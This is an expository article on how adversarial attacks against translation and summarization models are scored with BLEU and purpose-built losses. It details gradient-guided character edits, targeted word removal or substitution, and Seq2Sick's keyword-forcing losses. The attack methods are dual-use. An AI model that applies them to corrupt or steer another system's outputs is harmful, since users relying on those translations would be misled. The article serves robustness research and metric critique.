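# BLEU, similarity metrics and purpose-built losses in adversarial attacks on text generation

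## What BLEU computes and which texts attack papers compare with it

An adversarial attack on a text-generating model is a deliberate, usually small change to the model's input that makes the output wrong. The changed input counts as an adversarial example if the model fails on it but a correct model would not. Research on adversarial attacks began with image classifiers and later turned to sequence-to-sequence models, which read one text and write another, as in translation or summarization.

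An attack on a classifier is easy to score because the label either flips or stays the same. A sentence has many acceptable translations, so anyone attacking a translation system has to measure how much the output changed, and should also show that the input barely changed. Early papers often used BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy), a word-overlap score from machine translation, for one or both of these measurements. Whether BLEU is suitable depends a good deal on which two texts it compares.

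The clean output is the model's output for the original input, and the adversarial output is its output for the altered input. A reference is a correct output for the original input, written by a human. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for a particular output or word. White-box attackers use the model's parameters and gradients (the gradients show which small changes would move the output most), while black-box attackers see only the model's outputs. An attack's adversarial loss is the quantity it minimizes or maximizes during its search. A self-defined loss is an adversarial loss that researchers write for one specific goal, such as forcing a chosen word into the output. The success rate is the share of attacked inputs that pass the attack paper's test of success, so success rates from papers with different tests are not comparable.

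In *Seq2Sick* (2018), Cheng, Yi and colleagues attacked translation and summarization models. They searched for altered inputs with a loss of their own, then used BLEU to report how similar the inputs had stayed to the originals. Michel, Li and colleagues also searched with their own loss in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019), but they used several similarity metrics to judge both inputs and outputs. A later revision of *Seq2Sick* contrasts its reliance on "the BLEU score and self-defined loss functions" with Michel and colleagues' metrics. This contrast is a little misleading because it combines the search for an altered input with the scoring of the result.

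For images the size of a change is hardly in dispute. An image is a long list of numbers, an attacker adds a small amount to each, and a norm of the difference vector $\delta$ gives the size of the whole change:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 2$ the norm is Euclidean length, and as $p$ grows it approaches the largest change to any pixel value. If the norm is small enough, nobody sees the difference, even when every pixel has changed. Michel and colleagues point out that text has no agreed equivalent. A reader notices a single swapped letter, and a single swapped word can turn "he's very friendly" into its opposite. Counting the changed words does not help much, since a typo and a one-word reversal of meaning both count as one change.

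### The calculation

Kishore Papineni, Salim Roukos, Todd Ward and Wei-Jing Zhu of IBM introduced BLEU in 2002 as a cheap, fast stand-in for human graders of translations. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, BLEU is based on the share of the candidate text's n-grams that also occur in the text it is compared with:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{cand}}(g),\ \text{count}_{\text{ref}}(g)\big)}{\sum_g \text{count}_{\text{cand}}(g)}$$

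The sums run over the distinct n-grams $g$ of the candidate. The minimum in the numerator is the "clipping": a candidate that repeats "the" five times gets credit for one "the" if the other text has only one. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions times a brevity penalty (BP), where $c$ is the length of the candidate and $r$ the length of the reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \min\big(1,\ e^{\,1 - r/c}\big)$$

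The result lies between 0 and 1. Many papers multiply it by 100.

Cheng and colleagues supply a sentence that shows what this arithmetic does: "policeman helps protesters to keep the assembly in order". Change "helps" to "arrests" and compare the new sentence with the old one. Eight of the nine words match. Of the eight two-word sequences, the two that contain "arrests" fail, which leaves 6/8, and in the same way the longer sequences give 5/7 and 4/6. The lengths are equal, so there is no penalty, and

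$$\text{BLEU} = \Big(\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{6}{8}\cdot\tfrac{5}{7}\cdot\tfrac{4}{6}\Big)^{1/4} \approx 0.75$$

This is a high score for a sentence that now means the opposite. The brevity penalty lowers the scores of fragments. When "To keep the assembly" is compared with the full sentence, all four of its n-gram precisions are perfect, but the penalty reduces its score to 0.29.

The position of the changed word affects the BLEU score more than its meaning does. If the attacker replaces "keep" with "maintain" instead of changing "helps", the change falls in the middle of the sentence and breaks three of the three-word sequences and four of the four-word ones. The score drops to 0.60, below the score for "arrests", although the meaning has hardly changed. Replacing the first word with any other word gives 0.86.

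The paraphrase "the officer is helping demonstrators keep the gathering orderly" shares "keep" and one "the" with the original (clipping excludes the second "the"), so $p_1 = 2/9$. It shares one two-word sequence, "keep the", so $p_2 = 1/8$. No three-word sequence matches, so $p_3 = 0$. This makes the geometric mean zero, so plain BLEU gives the paraphrase the same score as a random string.

### Single sentences, smoothing and tokenization

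Such zeros are rare when BLEU is computed over a whole test set, as its inventors intended. Corpus-level BLEU adds up the matches and the totals over all sentences before dividing, and across thousands of sentences some four-word sequence is bound to match. The result is not an average of sentence scores, so a single sentence can have an outsized effect. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) replaced the last sentence of a Japanese-to-English system's output with one token repeated 10,000 times, and the corpus score fell from 25.5 to 18.7. When they replaced the same sentence with an empty line, the score stayed at 25.5. An attack that causes endless repetition in one output could therefore lower the corpus score enough to suggest damage to the whole test set.

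Attacks usually work on one sentence at a time, and BLEU needs smoothing to score single sentences. Smoothing is a rule that replaces a zero count with a small value. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) compared seven such rules. The first replaces a match count of zero with 0.1. Another adds 1 to both the matches and the total for every $n$ above 1. A third assigns 1/2 to the first zero, 1/4 to the next, and so on. The police paraphrase scores about 0.05 with the 0.1 rule, 0.17 with the add-one rule and 0.10 with the halving rule, so the choice of rule alone can change its score more than threefold.

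Smoothing also brought sentence scores closer to human judgment, but agreement remained low. Chen and Cherry took pairs of translations into English of which people had preferred one, and measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that the metric ranks as people did minus the share it ranks the other way. Unsmoothed BLEU reached 0.165 and the best smoothing rule 0.236. This means that BLEU gave the preferred translation the higher score in about 58% of pairs without smoothing and 62% with it, compared with 50% for random guessing. A sentence's BLEU score is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular attack succeeded.

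BLEU scores also depend on tokenization, the splitting of text into the units that BLEU counts as words. The German version of the police sentence is "Polizist hilft Demonstranten, die Versammlung in Ordnung zu halten". If "verhaftet" (arrests) replaces "hilft" (helps), the same translation scores 0.75 when the comma stays attached to its word and 0.78 when the comma counts as a separate word.

Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, describes BLEU as a family of methods whose settings authors often don't report. Switching between common ways of preparing the reference changed the same system's score by up to 1.8 points, more than the improvement many papers report. Adding a second reference translation to an English–Finnish test set raised another score from 22.04 to 25.25. To make scores comparable, Post wrote sacreBLEU, a program that takes plain text, applies its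 own fixed tokenization and prints a signature listing every setting, which authors can copy into their papers.

SacreBLEU scores still depend on the settings used. The program's documentation gives a Japanese test output that scores 2.1 with the default tokenizer and 14.5 with one made for Japanese. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example with glosses, which are written labels for signs. The default tokenizer splits the asterisk off glosses such as "GERN1*", and BLEU then counts the asterisks as matching words. One pair of gloss sentences scores 25.61 that way and 10.18 without tokenization. An attack that inserts stray symbols into words could run into the same effect. With the default settings in SacreBLEU's *bleu.py*, a three-word sentence scores 0 even against itself, because it contains no four-word sequence. The program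 logs a warning when someone scores single sentences without changing the setting responsible.

### Three pairs of texts

BLEU can compare any two texts, and researchers have used it on different pairs. An example in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation* (Niu, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) contains all of these pairs. The paper's model translated the Finnish sentence "Se kyllä tuntuu sangen luultavalta." as "It certainly seems very likely." When "tuntuu" was misspelled as "tumtuu", the translation became "It will probably darken quite probably." The human reference is "It certainly seems probable." The scores below treat the full stop as a word and use sacreBLEU's default smoothing, the halving rule.

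| Comparison | Texts scored | BLEU here | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference comparison | adversarial output against reference | 0.08 (clean output: 0.32) | low |
| Output comparison | adversarial output against clean output | 0.08 | low |
| Input comparison | altered input against original input | 0.38 | high |

So a paper may present a low BLEU score as evidence of a strong attack and a high one as evidence of a subtle attack, sometimes for the same sentence. Readers cannot tell whether a score favors the attack unless they know which texts were compared.

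The reference comparison is meant to measure how much the attack reduced quality, so it also needs the score before the attack. Niu and colleagues compare a hypothetical model that falls from 40 to 38 under noise with another that stays at 37. The first translates noisy text better but is more sensitive to noise. They therefore divide the score after the change by the score before. One minus that ratio is the relative decrease, which Michel and colleagues had used a year earlier, setting it to zero whenever an attack raises the score. In the Finnish example, the relative decrease is about three quarters.

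The output comparison requires no reference, which is useful when nobody has translated the test sentences. BLEU changes when the two texts are swapped, because the precisions and the brevity penalty both depend on which text is the candidate. Niu and colleagues compute it both ways and take the harmonic mean. *Masked Adversarial Generation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) and *Pseudo-Label Training and Model Inertia in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) both use their measure, but the latter uses a neural metric instead of BLEU for the reference comparison.

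A larger difficulty is that a changed output need not be a worse one, since a model may answer a typo with a different and equally good translation. This hardly mattered within a language pair in Niu and colleagues' experiments, where the output comparison correlated strongly with the ratio of reference scores (0.91 to 0.98). The two measures agreed less well between pairs. When about a tenth of the English words were misspelled, a standard model kept 82% of its BLEU score into Japanese and 74% into German, but the Japanese outputs overlapped less with their clean versions (55, against 61 for German). BLEU does not compare well across target languages, so this discrepancy may not mean much. Their noise was also random, whereas an attack searches for inputs that maximize some measure of damage, and the correlation may not hold under such a search.

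Cheng and colleagues used the input comparison and took high BLEU as evidence that their altered sentences stayed close to the originals. BLEU's insensitivity to meaning does the most harm in this comparison. With the rest of the sentence unchanged, "policeman hleps protesters" and "policeman arrests protesters" both score 0.75 as altered inputs, but only the typo leaves the correct translation unchanged. Given "arrests", a faultless English–German system would write "verhaftet", and its score against the old reference could drop from 1 to 0.78 even though it made no mistake. In the case Cheng and colleagues had in mind, the German output has "verhaftet" where the correct translation has "hilft", a grave error that also scores 0.78.

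### Why attack authors took it up, and an early objection

Researchers who developed these attacks mostly worked on translation, where BLEU was the standard metric. Marie and colleagues reviewed 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020 and found BLEU scores in 98.8% of them. In 74.3%, BLEU was the only measure of quality, with no human evaluation, although researchers had proposed at least 108 new metrics over the same decade. Attack papers that reported a fall in BLEU were therefore using the score their readers already used to rank the attacked systems. BLEU also takes very little computation and needs no trained model, and Chen and Cherry note that it works in any language once someone has decided how to split text into words. *TensorBLEU* (2025) still describes sacreBLEU as the gold standard for published scores.

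BLEU's inventors claimed that single-word matches reflect whether a translation carries the right content, that longer matches reflect whether it reads fluently, and that the total score agrees with human judges. Their evidence was BLEU's ranking of five Chinese-to-English systems and its ability to tell human translations from machine ones. This evidence did not cover single sentences, or pairs of sentences that an adversary had built to differ in one word.

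In 2006 Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued that even the original claim was too strong. BLEU checks word order only inside its n-grams. Cut a translation wherever two neighbouring words do not match a pair in the reference, and the pieces can go in any order without loss of a single match. A sentence of $k$ words with $b$ matching word pairs has $k - b$ pieces, hence at least

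$$(k - b)!$$

arrangements with a similar score. Their example was a machine translation of 18 words and punctuation marks that began "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". It had 10 matching pairs, which makes $8! = 40{,}320$ arrangements, among them one that starts "which will he was, when taken". For some sentences in the same evaluation the number exceeded $10^{73}$. The closer a text is to its reference, the fewer arrangements remain, so the objection has less force for lightly altered inputs. The "arrests" sentence has only $3! = 6$. One of them is "protesters to keep the assembly in order arrests policeman", which also scores 0.75.

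Their other complaints bear more directly on attacks. BLEU gives every word the same weight, so a missing "not" lowers the score no more than a missing "the". Synonyms count as errors unless some reference contains them, and replacing one non-matching word with another doesn't change the score. They also cite a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English systems, in which the entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. That entry was unusual because English speakers had chosen among machine-made phrases and edited the result. BLEU explained 14% of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning came through when the entry was included, and 87% when the comparison was limited to six similar automatic systems.

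Callison-Burch and colleagues still considered BLEU suitable for tracking broad changes to a single system, but not for measuring aspects of translation that it models badly or effects that are rare in the test set. Reporting how far one system's corpus score falls under heavy noise, as an attack paper might, is fairly close to the use they approved, while using BLEU to decide whether changing one word preserved a sentence's meaning is very far from it.

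## Character-level attacks on translation, scored by the fall in BLEU

Early tests of spelling errors in translation used BLEU to track one system's corpus score as its input got worse, a use close to the one Callison-Burch and colleagues had approved. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, corrupted the spelling in French, German and Czech transcripts of TED talks and scored the English translations against human references. They tested three systems: char2char, which reads single characters; Nematus, which reads subwords (frequent word fragments); and charCNN, which builds a vector for each word from its characters.

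The mildest of their artificial errors swapped two neighbouring letters inside every word of four letters or more, so that "noise" became "nosie". The others replaced one letter in each word with its neighbour on the keyboard, shuffled all the inner letters, or shuffled the whole word. For natural errors, they collected misspellings from Wikipedia edits and learners' essays and substituted them for the correct words wherever they could. This changed about 40% of the French and German words and half of the Czech ones.

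On German, charCNN scored 34.8 BLEU with clean input, 14.0 with natural errors, 9.3 with swaps, 6.4 with keyboard errors and 1.0 with fully shuffled words. Nematus fell from 34.2 to 3.4 with swaps and 0.6 with keyboard errors. Google Translate fell from 38.7 to 18.6 with natural errors in German, and running Google's spell-checker first raised the score only to 25.0. For Czech, the spell-checker lowered the score slightly.

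Belinkov and Bisk assumed that people can read scrambled words, and did not measure how much the altered text differed from the original. Their only check was weak evidence: one German speaker had no trouble translating a scrambled passage that the machines mistranslated. The assumption is plausible when only a word's inner letters are swapped. It is much less plausible when all the letters are shuffled, as in "iones" for "noise", because even a good translator might fail on such input, and it would then not be an adversarial example.

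### Choosing edits with the gradient

Belinkov and Bisk placed their errors at random, whereas Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, used the model's gradients to pick the edits that should do the most harm. They attacked a charCNN model trained on TED talks from the IWSLT 2016 translation campaign, again from French, German and Czech into English.

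Their method treats each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per letter of the alphabet that holds a 1 for the letter in question and 0 everywhere else. Changing letter $a$ to letter $b$ subtracts 1 from the entry for $a$ and adds 1 to the entry for $b$. Let $J(x, y)$ be the model's log-loss, which is high when the model finds the translation $y$ improbable for the source text $x$. For the $j$-th character of the $i$-th word, the gradient gives an estimate of how much the change would raise the loss:

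$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model give these derivatives for every letter at every position, and the attacker picks the replacement (a "flip") with the largest estimate. The other edits are combinations of flips. A swap is two flips, and deleting the "e" from "helps" amounts to flipping "e" to "l", "l" to "p", "p" to "s" and the final "s" to a blank.

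The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, which is only roughly true when one letter replaces another. When Ebrahimi and colleagues flipped one character in every word of the German test sentences, the estimated and true increases in loss had a rank correlation of 0.61, which they considered good enough for ranking edits.

They also rejected any edit that produced a word in the model's vocabulary. If an edit changes "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), the model is correct to put "nude" in the translation. The rule is a crude check on the input, since it blocks real words that the model knows but allows any nonsense string.

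### The floor effect

In the untargeted test the attacker edits every word once, all at the same time. The guided attacker uses the best edit for each word according to the gradient, and the random attacker uses any edit of the same kind. Ebrahimi and colleagues report these BLEU scores against the references:

| Edit | French (guided / random) | German (guided / random) | Czech (guided / random) |
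|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 4.27 / 6.98 | 4.50 / 6.87 | 4.31 / 6.09 |
| Insertion | 4.74 / 4.85 | 3.91 / 4.31 | 4.66 / 5.86 |
| Deletion | 4.99 / 5.86 | 5.63 / 5.73 | 6.30 / 6.62 |
| Swap | 4.87 / 5.20 | 4.94 / 4.74 | 6.05 / 5.82 |

Without an attack, the same models scored 37.54 for French, 31.81 for German and 26.44 for Czech. These clean scores come from beam search, a slightly better decoding method that keeps several partial translations at once, while the attacked models chose the likeliest word at each step. The two sets of scores are therefore not exactly comparable, but this hardly matters here because every attack brought the score down to between about 4 and 7. For German and Czech swaps, the random attacker lowered the score slightly more than the guided one. Measured from the clean German score, guided swaps lowered BLEU by 84% and random swaps by 85%.

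Flips are the exception, with gaps of about 2 to 3 points. An attacker who flips a letter chooses its replacement as well as its position, while one who swaps or deletes letters chooses only the position. A randomly chosen replacement is seldom the most damaging one.

The gaps are small because of a floor effect: when BLEU is already close to its minimum, a stronger attack can't lower it much further. The paper's later experiments suggest roughly where that floor lies. Shuffling all the letters of every word left the same kind of model with a BLEU of 4.75 for French, 4.20 for German and 4.78 for Czech. By this measure, one guided insertion per German word does as much damage as shuffling all the letters. The remaining points probably come from commas, "the", "of the" and other sequences that almost any English text shares with the references. The floor is not fixed, since Belinkov and Bisk's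 charCNN scored only 1.0 on fully shuffled German.

Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that an untargeted test on a system this brittle is the wrong way to compare attacks, and proposed attacks with specific goals instead. Their own results suggest that the brittleness is at least as much to blame as the missing goal. They trained one French model on random flips, insertions, deletions and swaps, after which it scored 32.62 BLEU on text with such errors and 13.60 on text with guided edits. Without this training, the model scored 6.85 and 5.36 respectively. The comparison is not quite fair because the trained model received the guided edits on top of random ones, so its input was more damaged. But a fall in BLEU can apparently separate a strong attack from a weak one when the weak one doesn't already ruin the translations.

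### Removing or replacing one word

A better argument for specific goals is that BLEU doesn't measure how harmful a mistranslation is. In 2017 Facebook's translation system turned an Arabic "good morning" into "attack them", and Israeli police arrested the man who had posted it. The system had mistaken the Arabic word for another that differs by one character. Ebrahimi and colleagues observe that "attack them" is a much worse error here than "fish bicycle". BLEU scores the two alike, since both have two words and neither shares a word with "good morning". An attacker who only wants to lower BLEU therefore has no reason to prefer the more harmful error.

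So they changed the loss. In what they call a controlled attack, the attacker wants a word $t$ to disappear from the translation. This might be a name, or a word such as "not" or "kidding" on which the meaning depends. The attacker maximizes

$$J(x, y_t)$$

which is the model's loss on that word alone. In their targeted attack a new word $t'$ must take the place of $t$, and the attacker maximizes

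$$-J(x, y_{t'})$$

which makes $t'$ as probable as possible. The search makes one edit after another and may change at most 20% of the characters in the sentence, though removing a word usually took far fewer edits than that.

Both losses ignore the rest of the sentence. An attacker could therefore remove a word by wrecking the whole translation, and the success test has to rule this out. Let $T$ be the clean output, $T_{adv}$ the adversarial output, and $T_p$ the output of a perfect attack, which is $T$ with the chosen word replaced by $t'$, or by an "unknown word" marker if the goal was only to remove it. The attack succeeds if

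$$\frac{\text{BLEU}(T, T_{adv})}{\text{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \ge \alpha$$

for a threshold $\alpha$ that the experimenter sets. The division is needed because even a perfect attack changes a word and so scores below 1 against $T$.

The table shows the range of the ratio with three of the paper's German examples and their published ratios. The scores in the two BLEU columns are calculated with the standard formula, counting punctuation marks and endings such as "'ve" as words, and they reproduce the published ratios.

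| Goal | Change to the German word | Effect on the English output | BLEU(T, T_adv) | BLEU(T, T_p) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| remove "damn" | verdammt → öberdammt | "damn" gone, second half of the sentence rewritten | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| "competition" → "throwaway" | Wettbewerb → erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt | "throwaway planet", and "like" became "as" | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| "feminist" → "ruin" | Feministin → FbeminisMin | only the chosen word changed | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

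All three attacks succeed when $\alpha$ is 0.5, but only the last one does when $\alpha$ is 0.8. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore plot the success rate over a range of thresholds.

In the untargeted test, a low BLEU score favored the attacker, who wanted an output far from the reference. Here the attacker wants a high score, because it means that the rest of the sentence survived. The comparison text is also different, because $T$ is the model's own output, mistakes included. An attack can therefore get a perfect ratio by preserving a bad translation. In the "damn" example, the clean output already ended in "so damn, so damn, so damn".

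Taken literally, the formula can count a completely failed attack as a success. If the output doesn't change, BLEU(T, T_adv) is 1 and the ratio exceeds 1, which meets any threshold up to 1. The ratio therefore needs a separate check that the chosen word is gone. A targeted attack also needs a check that the right word has replaced it, since "a safe bicycle" would have scored the same as "a safe ruin". The paper's edit counts cover only attacks that removed the word, but its definition of success doesn't mention this condition.

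The advantage of guided edits is much clearer in these counts than in the untargeted BLEU scores. To remove a word, the guided attacker changed 1.9 characters on average in French and the random attacker 7.7. The figures were 1.9 and 6.5 for German, and 1.5 and 5.3 for Czech. The guided attacker also ran the model about a quarter as often in French and German and a fifth as often in Czech, although computing and sorting the gradients took most of the time this saved.

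Replacing a word was much harder than removing one. Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly tried to substitute the word that the model had ranked second at that point in the sentence, as with "ruin". When they tried the word ranked hundredth, as with "throwaway", the attack succeeded less than a tenth as often.

Even a small number of edits can make an input unreadable. The sentence with "Wettbewerb" has 81 characters, so the 20% limit allows 16 edits, all of which may fall on that one ten-letter word. No German reader would recognize "Wettbewerb" in "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", and a perfect translator could not render it either. "FbeminisMin" is a fairer test because the original word is still recognizable. The success rate treats both kinds of change the same because it does not compare the altered input with the original. Ebrahimi and colleagues left for future work the question of which character changes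 affect readability least.

### Typing errors and newer translation models

All these systems were built around recurrent networks, which read a sentence step by step and which transformers and large language models have since displaced. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, repeated the typing-noise experiment on four newer models and replaced BLEU with COMET, a neural network that scores a translation from the source, the translation and a reference. They put errors into 10% to 100% of the words and fitted a straight line to the loss of quality. The slope of this line is the number of COMET points, out of 100, that a model would lose if every word contained an error. For English to German they found:

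| Model | COMET, clean input | Slope, swapped letters | Slope, keyboard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS (small, one language pair) | 84.6 | −73.6 | −74.1 |
| NLLB (202 languages) | 87.8 | −22.5 | −26.2 |
| Tower (language model tuned for translation) | 88.2 | −19.4 | −28.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.5 | −3.9 | −8.2 |

The models perform similarly on clean text but very differently on misspelled text. OPUS is also a transformer, so the switch away from recurrent networks cannot explain the improvement. Size doesn't fully explain it either, since two multilingual models of about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters behaved quite differently, and one degraded nearly as much as OPUS. Spell-checking the input, which had only partly helped Google Translate, raised OPUS's score by more than 40 points on heavily misspelled text but made GPT-3.5 slightly worse. Peters and Martins placed their errors at random,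 so their slopes don't measure how these models would handle edits chosen with the gradient. Random errors no longer ruin every model's translations, so comparing them with guided edits would be more informative now than in 2018.

They also used BLEU in their experiment on social media posts. They had corrected versions of the posts but no reference translations, so they scored each model's translation of the raw post against its translation of the corrected one. From German to English, Tower was the least stable of the four models by this measure, with a score of 74.6, just below OPUS at 75.4. A neural metric that estimates quality without a reference put the loss from the errors at 2.2 points for Tower and 4.0 for OPUS. If the neural metric is right, Tower's translations lost only about half as much quality as OPUS's even though their wording changed slightly more, and BLEU alone would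 rank the two models in the wrong order.

RoCS-MT, first released in 2023, combines raw English Reddit posts, corrected versions and reference translations in five languages, although Peters and Martins knew of no such collection. Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025*, revised the collection and used it to test the systems entered in that year's main translation competition. With all three kinds of text, researchers can measure both how much real-world errors change an output and how much they harm it.

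More realistic typos are easier for language models to handle. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) generated errors from the keyboard layouts of twelve languages, and people judged these more natural than random edits in six of the seven languages tested. A small Gemma 3 model's translation score fell from 35.4 to 29.7 as keyboard typos increased from one to seven per ten words, and from 35.5 to 24.2 with random edits. The paper doesn't name the metric for these scores, so they can't be compared with the BLEU figures from 2018.

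Misspellings can also be put in the instruction to a language model, leaving the text to be translated intact. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) tested six models this way in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*. They used chrF, which counts shared character sequences instead of shared words, to measure both how far the instruction had changed and how good the translation was. They also scored the translations with COMET, but did not rely on it alone because it is unreliable on unusual outputs. Misspelled instructions mainly led the models to add unwanted text or answer in the wrong language. The translations themselves lost fairly little quality, and the choice of instruction mattered more than most realistic errors in it.

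Newer systems still lose quality when the damage is heavier than a typo. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) randomly altered subwords in English texts and scored the translations with xCOMET, a metric related to COMET that ranges from 0 to 1. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 0.97 to 0.91 for German and from 0.95 to 0.84 for Czech. The score of NLLB, the older multilingual model, fell from 0.94 to 0.77 for German and from 0.89 to 0.66 for Czech.

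## Seq2Sick: BLEU on the inputs and purpose-built losses for the outputs

Ebrahimi and colleagues changed single characters and used BLEU to check that their attack preserved the rest of the translation. Cheng and colleagues' attack, Seq2Sick, targets models that take whole words as input. These models treat a misspelled word as an unknown word, so an attacker gains little from choosing the letters. Seq2Sick instead replaces words with others from the model's vocabulary.

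The attack has two versions. A non-overlapping attack should produce an output that shares no words with the clean output. A targeted keyword attack should make one or more chosen words appear in the output. Cheng and colleagues left out the ordinary untargeted attack as too easy, because changing only "a" to "the" in the output would count as a success.

### Searching among real words

A word-level model first turns each input word into an embedding, a vector that lies near the vectors of similar words. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the embeddings of the original input, $\delta_i$ the change to the $i$-th of them, and $W$ the set of embeddings of all the words the model knows. Seq2Sick looks for the changes that solve

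$$\min_{\delta}\; L(X+\delta) + \lambda_1 G(\delta) + \lambda_2 E(\delta) \quad \text{subject to } x_i + \delta_i \in W \text{ for every } i$$

with the two penalties

$$G(\delta) = \sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2, \qquad E(\delta) = \sum_i \min_{w \in W} \|x_i + \delta_i - w\|_2$$

Here $L$ is the adversarial loss, which is low when the output is what the attacker wants. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how heavily the search penalizes changing many words and moving away from real ones, respectively.

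The first penalty, $G$, is a group lasso, which treats all the numbers in one word's vector as a group. Attacks on images often penalize the squared length of the change, but that penalty shrinks a change less and less as it gets smaller, so the search ends with a small change to nearly every word. Such changes are harmless in an image, but in text most of them turn into different words. With the group lasso, each step shortens every $\delta_i$ by the same amount, whatever its length, and sets it to zero if it was already shorter than that, so most words stay unchanged.

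The second penalty, $E$, measures how far each altered vector is from the nearest real word. A gradient step usually ends between words, and the nearest one may be far away. When Cheng and colleagues rounded to real words only at the end of the search, the keyword attack failed on all 100 news sentences they tried. They therefore project after every step, replacing each vector with the closest embedding in $W$ before computing the next gradient. $E$ is always zero for a sequence of real words, so it can influence the search only between projections.

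### Losses made from the model's word scores

At each output position the model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and normally outputs a word with a high score. Let $z_t^{(y)}$ be the logit of word $y$ at position $t$ when the model reads the altered input, and let $s_t$ be the word at position $t$ of the clean output. The word $s_t$ loses its place as soon as any other word has a higher logit:

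$$z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{y \neq s_t} z_t^{(y)} < 0$$

The loss for the non-overlapping attack adds up these differences over all $M$ positions and gives each one a lower limit of $-\epsilon$:

$$L_{\text{non-overlap}} = \sum_{t=1}^{M} \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\ z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{y \neq s_t} z_t^{(y)}\Big\}$$

If the original word has a logit of 7 at some position and the best alternative has 5, that position adds 2 to the loss. If $\epsilon$ is 1 and the alternative rises to 8, the position contributes −1, and it stays at −1 however far the alternative rises after that. A function of this shape is called a hinge loss. Without the limit, a huge lead at one position could offset several positions where the original word still has the highest logit, and the search could keep lowering the loss without changing those words.

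The number $\epsilon$ is the confidence margin. At zero, the search stops working on a position once two words tie. A larger margin requires a clear lead, which according to Cheng and colleagues raises the success rate but takes more iterations. A larger margin probably also helps because a clear lead is more likely to survive beam search, which doesn't always output the top word at each step.

For a single keyword $k$ the difference is reversed, because the attacker now wants $k$ to have the highest logit. The position doesn't matter, so the loss uses whichever one is closest to success:

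$$L_{\text{keyword}} = \min_{t}\ \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\ \max_{y \neq k} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k)}\Big\}$$

With several keywords, Cheng and colleagues add up one such term per keyword, which creates a problem they call keyword collision. Suppose the attacker wants both "police" and "arrest" in the output. At the first position, the top word has a logit of 6 and both keywords have 5. At the second position, "arrest" is 4 below the top word. Both keywords are closest to the top at the first position, but only one of them can appear there. If "police" takes that position with a logit of 7, "arrest" is still only 2 below it, so the search keeps trying to place "arrest" in a position that is already taken.

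Seq2Sick addresses this with a mask that sets the loss to infinity at any position where a keyword is already the top word, so "arrest" needs a different position. Taken literally, though, the formula masks the position for every keyword, including the one that occupies it. "Police" would then have to appear a second time to lower its own term, and the margin would never come into play, because no keyword is the top word at an unmasked position. The accompanying text describes the mask as applying only to the remaining keywords, which is the reading that works.

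### BLEU as a count of changed words

Cheng and colleagues tested recurrent models that summarize news and translate English into German. The BLEU scores beside their success rates compare the original and adversarial inputs, not the outputs.

| Task and goal | Average input length | Success rate | BLEU, altered input against original | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Gigaword), no overlap | 30.1 | 86.0% | 0.828 | 2.17 |
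| Summaries (DUC2003), no overlap | 35.5 | 85.2% | 0.774 | 2.90 |
| Summaries (DUC2003), 1 keyword | 35.5 | 99.6% | 0.782 | 2.25 |
| Summaries (DUC2003), 2 keywords | 35.5 | 87.6% | 0.457 | 5.57 |
| Summaries (DUC2003), 3 keywords | 35.5 | 38.3% | 0.376 | 9.35 |
| Translation, no overlap | 11.5 | 89.4% | 0.349 | 3.5 |
| Translation, 1 keyword | 11.5 | 100.0% | 0.705 | 1.8 |
| Translation, 2 keywords | 11.5 | 91.0% | 0.303 | 4.0 |
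| Translation, 3 keywords | 11.5 | 69.6% | 0.205 | 5.3 |

The paper's abstract reports high success rates with fewer than three changed words. This is true of the non-overlapping attack on summaries and of single keywords, but not of the harder goals. For example, a translation attack with three keywords replaces nearly half of the sentence. Cheng and colleagues also tried single keywords on a transformer that reads subwords. The success rate was 17% lower, even though the attack changed the sentences more, with the BLEU score of the inputs falling by 0.13.

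The BLEU column adds little information beyond the number of changed words. Seq2Sick replaces words one for one, so the altered input always has as many words as the original and the brevity penalty never applies. Apart from chance matches, the score depends only on the length of the sentence and the positions of the replaced words. Replacing the fourth and eighth words of a 30-word sentence gives a BLEU of 0.82, about the same as the Gigaword row shows for 2.17 changes. The same two replacements in a 12-word sentence give 0.39. The translation attacks score lower partly because their sentences are short.

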